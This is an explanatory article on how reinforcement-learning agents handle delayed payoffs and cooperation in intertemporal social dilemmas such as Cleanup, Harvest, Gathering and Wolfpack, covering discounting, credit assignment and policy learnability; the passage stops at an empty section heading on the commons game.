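# Intertemporal social dilemmas and reinforcement learning: delayed payoffs, credit assignment and the learnability of cooperation

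## What intertemporal social dilemmas are and how reinforcement learners handle delay

In an intertemporal social dilemma, each member of a group gains immediately by acting selfishly, while the harm to the group comes later. A shared fishery is the standard example. A crew that lands an extra tonne of fish can sell it this week, but leaves too few fish to breed, so every boat in the harbour catches less in later seasons. Selfishness can also mean skipping shared work. A farmer who doesn't help with the yearly clearing of silt from an irrigation canal saves a few days' work now, but everyone gets less water the following summer. Models of rational, selfish actors predict that groups facing these dilemmas will fail to cooperate. But as Hughes, Leibo and colleagues point out in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), decades of fieldwork and laboratory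 experiments have found people who do cooperate.

Their paper belongs to a line of research that replaces the people with software agents. A researcher builds a small video-game world with a renewable resource, adds several agents, and trains them by reinforcement learning. Each agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues note in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) that agents that learn only from their own rewards usually do not come to cooperate in such worlds unless their designers modify them. That failure can have several causes, and distinguishing them requires some definitions.

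### Games played in steps

The formal setting is a *Markov game*, in which a fixed set of players acts over many steps in a world whose condition, called the *state*, can change. At each step, every player sees some part of the state and picks an action. The players' combined actions, together with chance, determine the next state, and each player receives its own reward. A matrix game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma is the special case with a single state, where actions never change the situation in the next round. A Markov game with more than one state can model a fishery, because the fish stock is part of the state.

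In the 2018 experiments, five agents moved about a grid. Each saw a window of 15 by 15 squares and had between eight and ten actions, all of them movements, rotations or the firing of a beam. None of these actions stands for cooperation. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had made this the starting point of the approach in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They argued that cooperativeness is a property of a *policy*, the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. They added that an agent often has to learn how to carry out a decision to cooperate while also learning whether to cooperate.

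The quantity that an agent tries to maximise is its *return*, the sum of its rewards over time with later rewards discounted:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 as their default, and so did Hughes and colleagues in 2025. At 0.99, an apple 100 steps from now counts for 0.37 of an apple today, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 0.01. At 0.95, an apple 100 steps away counts for only 0.006.

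The researcher chooses the discount factor as part of the training set-up, and it doesn't depend on how fast fish breed. Researchers tend to leave it out when they judge the outcome. For example, Hughes and colleagues (2018) calculated collective return from undiscounted sums of reward over an episode. A learner can therefore maximise its discounted training objective and still score badly on this measure.

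The agents in all three papers are *independent learners*. Each learns from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Because the others are learning too, that environment keeps changing, a problem called *non-stationarity*. Leibo and colleagues describe independence as a kind of bounded rationality, because no agent reasons about how the others will learn from what it does. In a dilemma, a fisherman may hold back in the hope that his neighbours will notice and follow, but an independent learner can discover such an effect only through its own returns, after enough episodes in which its restraint did lead others to hold back.

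In some newer software, the learners are not fully separate. The main training curves in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of such games built for speed, are for agents that share one neural network. Sharing makes training faster but also pushes all players towards the same conventions.

### How a late reward reaches an early action

*Temporal credit assignment* is the problem of identifying which earlier actions caused a later reward or loss. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Marvin Minsky's work of 1961 and restate it as the task of learning an action's influence on an outcome from finite experience. They illustrate it with a toy problem in which only the first move determines whether the episode ends in a reward. Later moves don't affect the outcome, so they are all trivially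 optimal. A learner cannot tell from a single run which move mattered.

The main tool for handling delayed payoffs is a *value estimate*. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the return an agent can expect from that state onwards under its current policy. With good estimates, the agent does not have to wait for a delayed loss to occur, because the value drops as soon as it moves into a worse state. Good estimates are hard to get. The agent starts with arbitrary numbers, and after each step it moves its estimate for the state it left towards the reward it received plus $\gamma$ times its estimate for the state it entered. Leibo and colleagues used a one-step rule of this kind, with values assigned to pairs of observation and action.

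Suppose a learner starts with every estimate at zero in an artificial chain of 100 states with a single reward at the end. On the first run, only the last state before the reward gains a positive estimate. On the second run, the state before that one gains a discounted copy. Positive estimates spread back one state per run, reaching the first state after about a hundred runs. This assumes that the learner replaces each estimate outright. Real learners move it only a small part of the way each time, although a neural network can recover some of the lost speed by generalising across similar states.

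A *k-step advantage* covers more of the distance at once. Hughes and colleagues trained their 2018 agents with an algorithm called A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which a neural network produces both a value estimate, the "critic", and a set of action probabilities, the "actor", while 24 copies of each agent play in parallel worlds. For an action at step $t$ the learner adds up the rewards of $k$ steps, appends the critic's estimate of everything after them, and subtracts what the critic had expected to begin with:

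$$A_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

A positive $A_t$ means that the outcome was better than the critic predicted, so the update makes the action more likely in that situation, while a negative $A_t$ makes it less likely. The size of the update is proportional to the size of $A_t$. The rewards in the sum may include *intrinsic rewards*, which a designer adds inside the agent to the rewards from the environment. A preference for fairness, for example, would enter the learning through these intrinsic rewards.

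A reward within the $k$-step window is credited to the action directly. A later reward counts only through $V(s_{t+k})$, so the critic must already have learned whether the state at step $t+k$ is good or bad. With $k = 20$, the chain above takes five runs instead of a hundred.

A longer window also makes the discounted sum noisier, because it includes everything else that happens in the meantime. Apples sprout at random, other agents take them, and the agent's own later moves are partly random because it is still exploring. If each step adds independent noise of the same size, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ the variance of the discounted sum is about 17 times that of a single step for a window of 20 steps, and about 44 times for a window of 100. Discounting also shrinks the effect that the learner needs to detect to 37 per cent of its size if it comes at the end of those 100 steps.

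A short window avoids that noise but relies more on the critic, so errors in the critic become errors in the advantage. The critic's forecast is weighted at 99 per cent with a one-step window and 37 per cent with a 100-step window. When the delay is long, information about the payoff must also pass through more estimates, each of which copies any error in the next. In a group, some estimates are out of date because the critic formed them while the other agents were following policies that they have since changed. Hughes and colleagues cover these problems in one sentence, which describes the learning of long-term consequences as high-variance and error-prone and cites a theoretical analysis by Kearns and Singh.

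A commons is even harder than the artificial chain because the delayed consequence is usually a missing reward. When an apple fails to grow, agents lose no points but collect fewer apples than they otherwise would have. Only a critic with a fair estimate of what the patch should have yielded can detect the shortfall.

When several agents share an environment, a learner must work out whose actions caused an outcome as well as which earlier actions did. Pignatelli and colleagues limit their survey to single agents and don't address how to divide credit among several. Suppose five agents eat from a patch in a shared orchard and the patch dies. Each learner has to separate the effect of its own eating from that of the other four. Ordinary action values, as the survey also points out, capture statistical correlation but not causation. If an agent happened to hold back while the others overate,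 its learning rule would lower the value of holding back because of damage the others caused.

### When a game counts as a dilemma

A game with delayed payoffs is a social dilemma only if its payoffs also meet certain conditions. For two players, Leibo and colleagues start from the four payoffs of matrix games: $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $S$ for the "sucker" who cooperates with a defector, and $T$ for the "temptation" of defecting against a cooperator. A dilemma requires $R > P$ and $R > S$. It also requires $2R > T + S$, so that players do better by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. Finally, players must have a reason to defect, which can be *greed* ($T > R$), *fear* ($P > S$) or both.

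To apply the test to a Markov game, researchers take one set of policies that count as cooperative and another that count as defecting, let them play one another, and use the resulting long-run payoffs as the four numbers. Cooperativeness usually comes in degrees, so researchers sort the policies by setting thresholds on some measured behaviour, and policies in the middle may belong to neither set.

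For five players a payoff matrix becomes unwieldy. Hughes and colleagues turned instead to the *Schelling diagram*, which has the number of *other* cooperators along its horizontal axis and two curves above it, one for what an additional cooperator would earn and one for what an additional defector would earn. Write $c(n)$ and $d(n)$ for these two payoffs when $n$ of the other $N-1$ players cooperate. The game is then a *sequential social dilemma* if three conditions hold:

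- $c(N-1) > d(0)$, so everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- $c(N-1) > c(0)$, so a cooperator would rather have company than be the only one.
- $d(n) > c(n)$ for small enough $n$ (fear), or for large enough $n$ (greed), or both.

The condition about taking turns has dropped out of this version.

The published notation differs slightly from the one above and is inconsistent. Hughes and colleagues write $R_c(\ell)$ for the average payoff of the cooperators when there are $\ell$ of them in total, so they plot $R_c(\ell+1)$ against $R_d(\ell)$. But they state the second condition as $R_c(N) > R_c(0)$, and $R_c(0)$ would be the average payoff of cooperators in a group that has none. The fear and greed conditions have a similar problem. In the two-player illustrations, the index takes the values 0 and 1, and the comparisons are correct only if it counts the other cooperators,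 as $n$ does above. Guo and colleagues reprinted the conditions unchanged.

Two classic matrix games show how to read the diagram. In Leibo and colleagues' version of Stag Hunt, a cooperator earns 4 if the other player cooperates and 0 if the other defects, while a defector earns 3 and 1 in the same two cases. The curves cross, so a player who expects the other to cooperate should also cooperate, and the only reason to defect is fear that the other will defect. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator earns 3 or 0 and a defector earns 4 or 1, so the defector's curve is always higher.

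A sequential social dilemma is *intertemporal* if defection gives the highest return over a short enough horizon. Formally, for any starting state and any policies for the rest of the group, the policy that earns an individual the most in the next $k$ steps is a defecting one for all sufficiently small $k$.

This extra condition concerns only the short run. The Schelling diagram shows whether defection also benefits an individual in the long run. A game with fear but no greed could meet the intertemporal condition, and a patient player among cooperators would then do best to cooperate. Its only difficulty would be seeing past the first few steps. Where the defector's curve is higher everywhere, seeing further ahead gives no reason to cooperate, at least for a player that takes the others' behaviour as fixed.

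### The rules of Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the experimental evidence comes from two games that Hughes and colleagues described in 2018. In both, an agent's only positive reward is 1 for each apple it eats. Agents can also fine one another with a beam that reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

*Cleanup* is a *public goods dilemma*, in which individuals give something up to provide a resource that everyone can use. Apples grow in an orchard, and a river some distance away fills with waste. At each step, new waste appears with probability 0.5 until it covers 40 per cent of the river. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing when it reaches 40 per cent. Every episode starts at that level, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. To clean, an agent must leave the orchard, walk to the river and fire a cleaning beam at waste a short distance ahead.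 Agents who stay in the orchard can eat the apples that grow as a result.

The printed growth formula seems to run backwards. According to the supplement to the 2018 paper, "for a given saturation $x$ of the river" apples spawn with probability $0.125x$. Read literally, a dirtier river would grow more apples, which contradicts the main text of the same paper. Later descriptions settle the direction. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) has

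$$\Pr(\text{apple}) = p_{\max} \cdot \frac{H_{\text{depletion}} - F}{H_{\text{depletion}} - H_{\text{abundance}}}$$

where $F$ is the polluted fraction of the river, $H_{\text{depletion}}$ the level above which nothing grows, and $H_{\text{abundance}}$ the level below which growth reaches its maximum, $p_{\max}$. The documentation of a recent port of the game, *Clean Up*, lists the defaults as 0.05 for the maximum and 0.4 and 0 for the two thresholds. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) likewise has growth falling from 5 per cent in a clean river to nothing at 40 per cent waste. Now 0.05 divided by 0.4 is exactly 0.125. So the $x$ in the original formula is probably the distance below saturation, 0.4 minus the polluted fraction, and the coefficient was right all along.

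The sources also differ on how fast the waste comes back. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams*, each clean cell of the river turns dirty with probability 0.5 per step, but at that rate a clean river would fill with waste almost at once and cleaning would be pointless. The other descriptions are far more plausible, with at most one new unit of waste per step for the whole river. On that reading, a hypothetical river of 100 cells would take about 80 steps to go from clean to barren if everyone stopped cleaning, and growth in the orchard would weaken gradually over those steps.

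*Harvest* is a *commons dilemma*, in which individuals gain by depleting a resource that everyone can use. Whether an apple grows back depends on how many uneaten apples remain within two squares, counted along rows and columns. The first two columns of this table come from the 2018 rules. The other two are calculated from them, assuming that the neighbouring apples remain and the agent picks the new apple as soon as it appears.

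| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait | Worth now at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | 0 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps | 0.66 |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps | 0.83 |

Picking from a dense cluster therefore does little harm, while picking from a thin one slows regrowth nearby. A sustainable policy takes apples from the dense regions and spares the ones that link patches. If agents pick the last apple in an area, apples never grow back there.

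McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, strengthened this feature in a variant called HarvestPatch, where apples grow in separate patches and a patch permanently stops growing them once it is empty. They call the last apple in a patch "endangered". An agent that eats it is rewarded immediately, whatever the others do, but an agent that leaves it is rewarded only after more apples have grown, and only if all the other agents leave it too.

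Agents have to learn different things to cooperate in the two games, because cooperating takes effort in Cleanup and restraint in Harvest. Both games also exist in several versions, and a result from one version may not hold in another. The documentation for *Clean Up* describes seven players instead of five, and a beam that removes its target from play for 50 steps instead of fining it. Guo and colleagues include layouts of the commons game in which agents can guard the entrance to a room of apples, making the commons more like private property.

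Nobody can write cooperative and defecting policies for games of this size by hand, so Hughes and colleagues trained them in modified versions of the games. In Harvest they prevented some agents from gathering apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small share in the group's reward to encourage them to clean. They then drew the Schelling diagrams from the returns. Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues (2019) interpret the curves in *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, the notes to an open-source copy of both games. In their reading, an individual can almost always gain by defecting, but the more agents defect, the worse every agent does.

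The diagrams establish a dilemma only between the particular policies that this training produced, although Hughes and colleagues take them as proof that the games themselves are social dilemmas. Neither curve includes, for instance, an agent that cleans only as long as others clean, so the diagrams don't show how such an agent would fare.

### Three obstacles in one apple

An invented example separates the reasons a learner might eat an apple that the group would rather it left alone. Suppose eating this apple gives a reward of 1 now but means 3 fewer apples about 100 steps later, because the patch around it thins out. At a discount factor of 0.99, those 3 apples are worth about 1.10 now.

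An agent that has the orchard to itself bears the whole loss from eating, which exceeds the gain by about 0.10, so it should refrain. If five agents share the orchard equally, the group's loss is the same, but each agent bears only a fifth of it, about 0.22. Eating leaves an agent ahead by 0.78, so a selfish agent should eat. Better foresight would not change this, because even with no discounting, the agent's share of the loss is 0.6 of an apple, less than the apple it gains. The remedy therefore has to change what the agent earns, for example through fines from other agents or through an intrinsic reward such as inequity aversion, a penalty for earning more or less than others.

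The discount factor alone can lead an agent to strip an orchard, even without any social conflict. At 0.95, the later loss shrinks to about 0.02, so even a sole owner should eat the fruit. The owner breaks even at a discount factor of about 0.989, just below the usual setting of 0.99. An experimenter who sees an agent strip an orchard should therefore first check whether the training objective favoured doing so.

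The second obstacle is credit assignment, which can keep the sole owner at 0.99 from learning to refrain, even though refraining gives the higher return. The owner has to detect a difference of 0.10 in returns that also vary for other reasons. Suppose their standard deviation is 5. If the owner tries each option $n$ times and compares the averages, the standard error of the difference is $5\sqrt{2/n}$, and the true difference reaches two standard errors only when $n$ is about 21,000. Even then, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. With the same noise, one of the five sharers needs only about 330 tries of each option to learn that eating gives the higher return.

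At one such choice every 100 steps, the owner would need a little over 4 million steps to try each option 21,000 times, well within the 40 million steps for which Leibo and colleagues trained their agents. But the calculation assumes that the owner keeps trying both options equally often while nothing else changes. A real learner that has drifted towards eating hardly ever tries restraint again. A good critic reduces the number of tries needed. If it explains enough of the variation to halve the standard deviation, the number falls to a quarter, roughly 5,200. Improvements of this kind would lead the owner to learn restraint, but the sharer would only learn sooner that eating earns more reward.

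Finally, even if restraint earns more reward and the noise is no problem, the agent still has to be able to learn restraint. *Policy learnability* is how readily a given learning method finds a given policy by trial and error, regardless of how much reward that policy earns once learned. To spare the right apple, an agent must tell it from all the others in a window of coloured squares, walk past it, and find food elsewhere. A cruder form of restraint, such as eating a bit less everywhere, gives up reward and may not save the patch. Eating whatever is nearest is a much simpler rule, and the agent has to learn most of it anyway.

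The asymmetry is plainer in Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues stress in their 2025 paper that a contribution there is a sequence of actions, which agents carry out with varying skill, and that an agent must move and aim fairly well to have a noticeable effect on the river. A beginner that goes to clean gives up apples and gets very little in return, so its early experience discourages a policy that might earn high rewards after practice. Leibo and colleagues had already argued that one of the two behaviours may be much easier to learn than the other, and that no adjustment of the payoffs in a matrix game can represent this.

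A single change to an agent can affect more than one obstacle, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Hughes and colleagues named two difficulties, collective action and temporal credit assignment, and proposed that inequity aversion eases both. Suppose the sharer in the apple example receives an intrinsic penalty of 0.8 when it eats. Its gain of 0.78 becomes a small loss, so its incentive changes. The penalty is also immediate, so the agent no longer has to link eating to a consequence 100 steps later. If it then stops eating, we cannot tell from that alone whether the penalty's size or its timing caused the change.

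## Gathering and Wolfpack: cooperation and defection as skills of unequal difficulty

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues built two games, Gathering and Wolfpack. Defecting takes more skill to learn than cooperating in Gathering, while the reverse is true in Wolfpack. When given larger neural networks, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

### Two games for two players

In Gathering, two agents collect apples from the same patch. Each apple is worth 1 and grows back a fixed number of steps after an agent takes it. Either agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice drops out of the game for a fixed time. Hitting a rival earns no reward directly, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while. Leibo and colleagues treated frequent firing as defection and measured it as the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in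 play.

In Wolfpack, the two agents are wolves chasing a single prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a fixed capture radius receives a reward. A wolf that makes the catch alone earns $r_{\text{lone}}$, and if both are within the radius, each earns a larger amount, $r_{\text{team}}$. The larger reward represents the idea that two wolves can guard a carcass from scavengers. Hunting alone counts as defection. Agents learned to cooperate in two ways. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited beside it for its partner.

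Each learner was a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates the return from each of the agent's eight possible actions, given what the agent sees. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, except when it acts at random to explore. The share of random actions fell from 100 to 10 per cent during training. By default, the networks had two hidden layers of 32 units, the discount factor was 0.99 and an episode lasted 1,000 steps. The agents learned from a store of the most recent 100,000 steps, or about 100 episodes.

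The agents responded to their environments much as one would expect. After 40 million steps of training in Gathering, they fired most when apples grew back slowly and a hit removed the rival for a long time. These differences appeared early, and when further training changed the firing rate, the rate almost always rose. In Wolfpack, a larger team bonus or a larger capture radius led to more joint captures.

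### From trained policies to payoff matrices

To test whether the games were social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues classified policies as cooperative or defecting by the version of the game in which the agents had trained. For Gathering, the cooperators came from versions with plentiful apples and short removals, and the defectors from versions with scarce apples and long removals. For Wolfpack, the cooperators came from versions with a large radius and bonus, and the defectors from versions where both were small. The researchers then paired policies from the two sets, one episode at a time, until the average rewards settled, which gave them a payoff matrix for each setting of the game.

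A limitation of this method is that the matrix records how agents trained with plentiful apples perform when apples are scarce. An agent that had learned to live peacefully under scarcity might do better, for example because it had learned to dodge.

In Gathering, most of the settings that met the conditions for a dilemma had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent gains by removing a peaceful rival and taking all the apples. It also loses by staying peaceful against an aggressive rival, because it never gets time alone with the apples. If it were aggressive too, the two would take turns removing each other and each would get some time alone. Wolfpack's payoffs varied more, matching a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or Chicken depending on the setting. In Chicken, a player benefits from exploiting a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both.

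### What a larger network changed

The researchers then kept the games the same and compared two sizes of network. Network size had opposite effects on defection in the two games. According to *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary for general readers, the larger network was consistently more aggressive than the smaller one in Gathering as apples became scarcer, but it made fewer lone captures in Wolfpack.

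Their explanation is that defection is the harder skill in Gathering and cooperation is the harder skill in Wolfpack. Picking apples in Gathering is almost the same task whether or not a rival is nearby, but to defect, an agent has to find a moving target, line up with it and hit it twice. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore the other wolf, whereas a cooperative one must keep track of its partner and either travel with it or hold back at the right moment. A small network may manage only the simpler behaviour. The division isn't perfectly clean, since two peaceful agents in Gathering also need to coordinate to avoid wasting time by heading for the same apple.

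None of this appears in a payoff matrix, which records what each behaviour earns once agents have learned it. Both games have settings with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, so someone working only from the matrices would treat those settings as the same situation and have no reason to expect that one change to the learner would push behaviour in opposite directions in the two games.

The comparison would be tighter if the two games' payoffs had matched. Leibo and colleagues plotted the effect of network size in Wolfpack across a range of team bonuses, without separating out the settings that were Prisoner's Dilemmas. In a Stag Hunt, a wolf with a cooperative partner does best by cooperating, so learners that reach mutual cooperation have a reason to continue it. Different payoffs could therefore explain part of the contrast between the two games.

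Hughes and colleagues later used the idea of unequal difficulty to explain how cooperation might last. An agent that already cooperates has to discover defection by exploring, and at first it will defect badly. If the eventual gain is smaller than what it loses while practising, it may never switch. On this argument, the difficulty of learning to defect can protect a group, at least until its agents have a better network or train for longer.

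### When defection is the investment

Leibo and colleagues also varied the discount factor. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more readily in both games, which looks odd if one thinks of defection as a failure of foresight.

The researchers suggest that a likely reason in Gathering is that aggression is rewarded only later. Suppose two agents share an orchard and each picks one apple every 5 steps on average. One of them spends 10 steps chasing the other and picks nothing, then has the orchard to itself for 50 steps and picks twice as fast. At a discount factor of 0.99, it gives up 1.9 apples in present value during the chase and gains 7.1 afterward. At 0.9, it gives up 1.3 and gains only 0.7, so it should leave its rival alone. When apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, an agent gains nothing from having the orchard to itself at any discount factor, and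 the agents in the experiment did not learn to defect under those conditions.

Gathering is a sequential social dilemma in many of its settings, but it lacks the timing of an intertemporal one, because defection doesn't bring the most reward in the short run. An agent with an apple in reach gets the most reward over the next few steps by picking it, which is also what a peaceful agent does. Harvest has the opposite timing, because greed is rewarded at once and restraint later. A longer horizon or better credit assignment therefore favours whichever behaviour has the later reward, whether that is cooperation or defection.

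In games where that behaviour is cooperation, patience does help. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, work this out for a game with two states. A player can pay a cost $c$ to give its partner a benefit, which is $b_A$ if the environment is productive and $b_B$, a smaller amount, if it is degraded. Mutual cooperation keeps the environment productive or restores it, and any defection leaves it degraded on the next step. If both players otherwise always cooperate, a single defection saves $c$ now and loses $b_A - b_B$ one step later. Defecting is therefore a mistake when

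$$\gamma\,(b_A - b_B) > c$$

With a cost of 1 and benefits of 4 and 2, for example, the discount factor must exceed 0.5. Geng and colleagues show that this is the condition for unconditional cooperation to be a stable outcome of Q-learning when the estimates are stored in a table. Leibo and colleagues' agents also use Q-learning, but store their estimates in a neural network. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma study in which raising the discount factor enlarged clusters of cooperators until everyone cooperated.

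The Wolfpack result doesn't fit this account. Waiting for a partner means giving up a reward now for a larger one later, so patient wolves should be more willing to wait. Suppose a wolf has reached the prey while its partner is still 10 steps away, and that after every capture it needs 50 steps to reach the next prey. Always waiting is better than never waiting if

$$\frac{r_{\text{team}}}{r_{\text{lone}}} > \frac{\gamma^{-10} - \gamma^{50}}{1 - \gamma^{50}}$$

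For cooperation to be worthwhile, the team reward has to be 2.88 times the lone reward at a discount factor of 0.9, but only 1.27 times at 0.99. Yet the agents with the higher discount factor hunted alone more often, and Leibo and colleagues give no reason for this. A longer horizon may also make returns noisier and harder to estimate, which would make cooperation harder to learn because it needs finer judgement, even though the incentive to cooperate is stronger. This is a guess that the experiment doesn't test.

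Enlarging the store of experience from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps made agents defect less in both games, the opposite of the effect of raising the discount factor. Leibo and colleagues point out that a larger store gives an agent more experience of the other's policy. They think that this helps an agent in Gathering to evade the beam more than to aim it, and gives the wolves in Wolfpack more opportunity to learn to hunt together. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the result. A larger store also holds more out-of-date experience, up to about 1,000 episodes' worth, from when the other agent followed policies it has since dropped. The experiment does not separate the effect of having more experience from the effect of having older experience.

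### How well network size measures difficulty

Leibo and colleagues inferred how difficult each behaviour is from the effect of network size, rather than measuring how long it takes to learn. But a larger network can represent more complicated skills and may also estimate delayed rewards more accurately. In both games, the behaviour that takes more skill is also rewarded later, since aiming the beam comes before the extra apples and waiting for a partner comes before the team bonus. Better value estimates alone could therefore have produced both results. The discount-factor result in Wolfpack is some evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

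A direct test would change the difficulty of the skill without changing the payoffs. In Gathering, the experimenter could give agents automatic aim. If small networks then became as aggressive as large ones, the difficulty of aiming had limited their aggression. The experimenter could also train an agent against a fixed partner and count the steps it needs to master each behaviour, which would avoid the complication of two agents learning at once.

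The evidence also covers only two games, two network sizes and one algorithm, and the default network is so small that capacity may matter much more for it than for the networks of later work. Neither size had memory, since each network received only the current view. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a policy that cannot condition on the past can sustain only mutual defection, while one bit of memory is enough for a policy that sustains cooperation by punishing defection. The paper concludes that a reported cooperation rate is a property of the combination of algorithm, memory and discount factor. An agent in Gathering that stays peaceful until somebody shoots at it would need to remember being shot at, which a wider network without memory can't do.

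Changing how much agents explore can also change the outcome, even when payoffs stay the same. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents sharing one deep Q-network cooperated less as exploration increased. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), judging by its title, reports the opposite effect for a different kind of learner and game. Leibo and colleagues used one exploration schedule throughout, so their experiment doesn't show whether a different schedule would have changed the gap between small and large networks.

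### More direct measurements

Some recent studies measure how hard cooperation is to reach by starting learners from many different policies and counting how many end up cooperating. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) started pairs of learners from 441 points on a grid in a Stag Hunt. Ordinary policy-gradient learners, which adjust their action probabilities towards higher returns, reached mutual cooperation from 27.0 per cent of these points. The figure rose to 42.6 per cent when each agent also considered how its behaviour would change the other's learning. Neither player in a Stag Hunt gains by abandoning mutual cooperation, so the remaining failures came from not reaching it rather than from leaving it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the corresponding success rates were 8 per cent and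 32 to 37 per cent.

The learning rule also matters in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026), which studies grim trigger, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates until the other player defects and defects from then on. The paper proves that, for an intermediate range of discount factors, between 1/16 and 3/4 of starting points lead both players to grim trigger. For patient players who rarely explore, updating value estimates gradually instead of replacing them outright at each update can enlarge that share.

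Cooperation in a matrix game takes no practice, so the skill gap in Gathering and Wolfpack does not arise there. It is hard to reach largely because cooperating with an unreliable partner is risky, and that risk can be calculated from the payoffs. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026), for example, uses a Stag Hunt in which mutual cooperation pays 5, playing safe pays 2 and cooperating alone pays −5. If the other player cooperates with probability $p$, cooperation is the better choice when $5p - 5(1-p) > 2$, or when $p$ is above 0.70. Learners that start below that threshold tend to drift away from cooperation.

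Grid games involve skill, and researchers can separate the incentive problem from the learning problem in them by giving every agent the same pooled reward. An agent then has no reason to free-ride, so any remaining shortfall must come from learning. In Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, Guo and colleagues recorded an average return of 0 for agents trained on their own rewards and 970 for agents trained on a pooled reward. But agents that gave others' rewards half the weight of their own reached 1,780, with a standard deviation of 340. The same algorithm therefore achieved little more than half of its potential return when the agents' interests were fully aligned. Guo and colleagues link this shortfall to credit assignment, because an agent rewarded for everyone's apples cannot easily tell which ones its own work produced. Most of the shortfall may therefore come from pooling the reward rather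 than from the difficulty of cleaning.

Attempts to measure incentives alone also have trouble separating them from the difficulty of learning. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) looks for the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while the group still resolves the dilemma. A game where agents must give away most of their rewards has a wide gap between individual and collective interests. But the method estimates this share by training agents. If cooperation is hard to learn, they may need to share more before they find it, and the game will seem to have a sharper conflict than its payoffs imply.

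In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) start with agents that already cooperate, so the agents don't have to discover cooperation themselves. The agents first learned a small two-player version of Cleanup by copying a scripted policy, then continued training on rewards from the game. The researchers multiplied all rewards by a positive constant, which leaves every player's best policy unchanged. Yet larger multipliers made agents more likely to lose cooperation if their policy and value estimates shared layers of a network. Agents mostly kept cooperating when the researchers stopped errors in the value estimates from altering those shared layers. The result depended on the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the network. Under other optimiser settings, either every type of agent kept cooperating or even agents without a value estimate failed.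 Deep Q-networks have no separate policy for the value estimates to disturb, so this fault can't explain the results in Gathering or Wolfpack. But it shows that a detail of training can make agents lose a skill they already have, even when the game's incentives haven't changed. Repeating the network-size experiment with several algorithms and optimisers would show how much of the original difference comes from the games.

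## The commons game: sustainable alone, depleted in a group

One way to test whether a learner can cope with delayed harm is to give it an orchard to itself, where, like the sole owner in the apple example, it bears all the harm from its overeating. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) ran this test in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, then put twelve learners of the same kind into a larger orchard.

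Their commons game is the forerunner of Harvest and has the same kind of regrowth rule with different numbers. The chance of regrowth per step is zero with no apples nearby, 1 per cent with one or two, 5 per cent with three or four, and 10 per cent with five or more. Agents can also fire a beam that removes its target from the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't change either agent's reward directly, but the shooter gives up eating time and the target can't eat while it is out of the game. The learners were deep Q-networks with the same small layers and the same discount factor of 0.99 as the agents in Gathering.

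### One agent on a small map

The lone agent's returns rose steadily during training, and by the end it followed almost the best possible route around its map, harvesting without exhausting the supply. Depletion was possible there, since even a player moving at random sometimes ate every apple. The delays were also fairly long, as an apple with only one or two others nearby takes 100 steps on average to grow back. That future apple is worth about 0.50 now, by the same calculation as for Harvest. So this learner can handle delays of this length when it bears all the losses from its own overharvesting.

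We can't infer from this result why the same learner might fail in a group, because the group experiment differed in several ways at once. The twelve agents played on a much larger open map, which the researchers designed so that one agent couldn't eat everything but several together easily could. Each agent also had eleven neighbours who kept changing their behaviour, and whose eating obscured the effects of its own. And each agent suffered only a fraction of the harm its own eating caused. Depletion in the group could therefore come from worse incentives, harder credit assignment, or both.

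### Plenty, depletion and recovery

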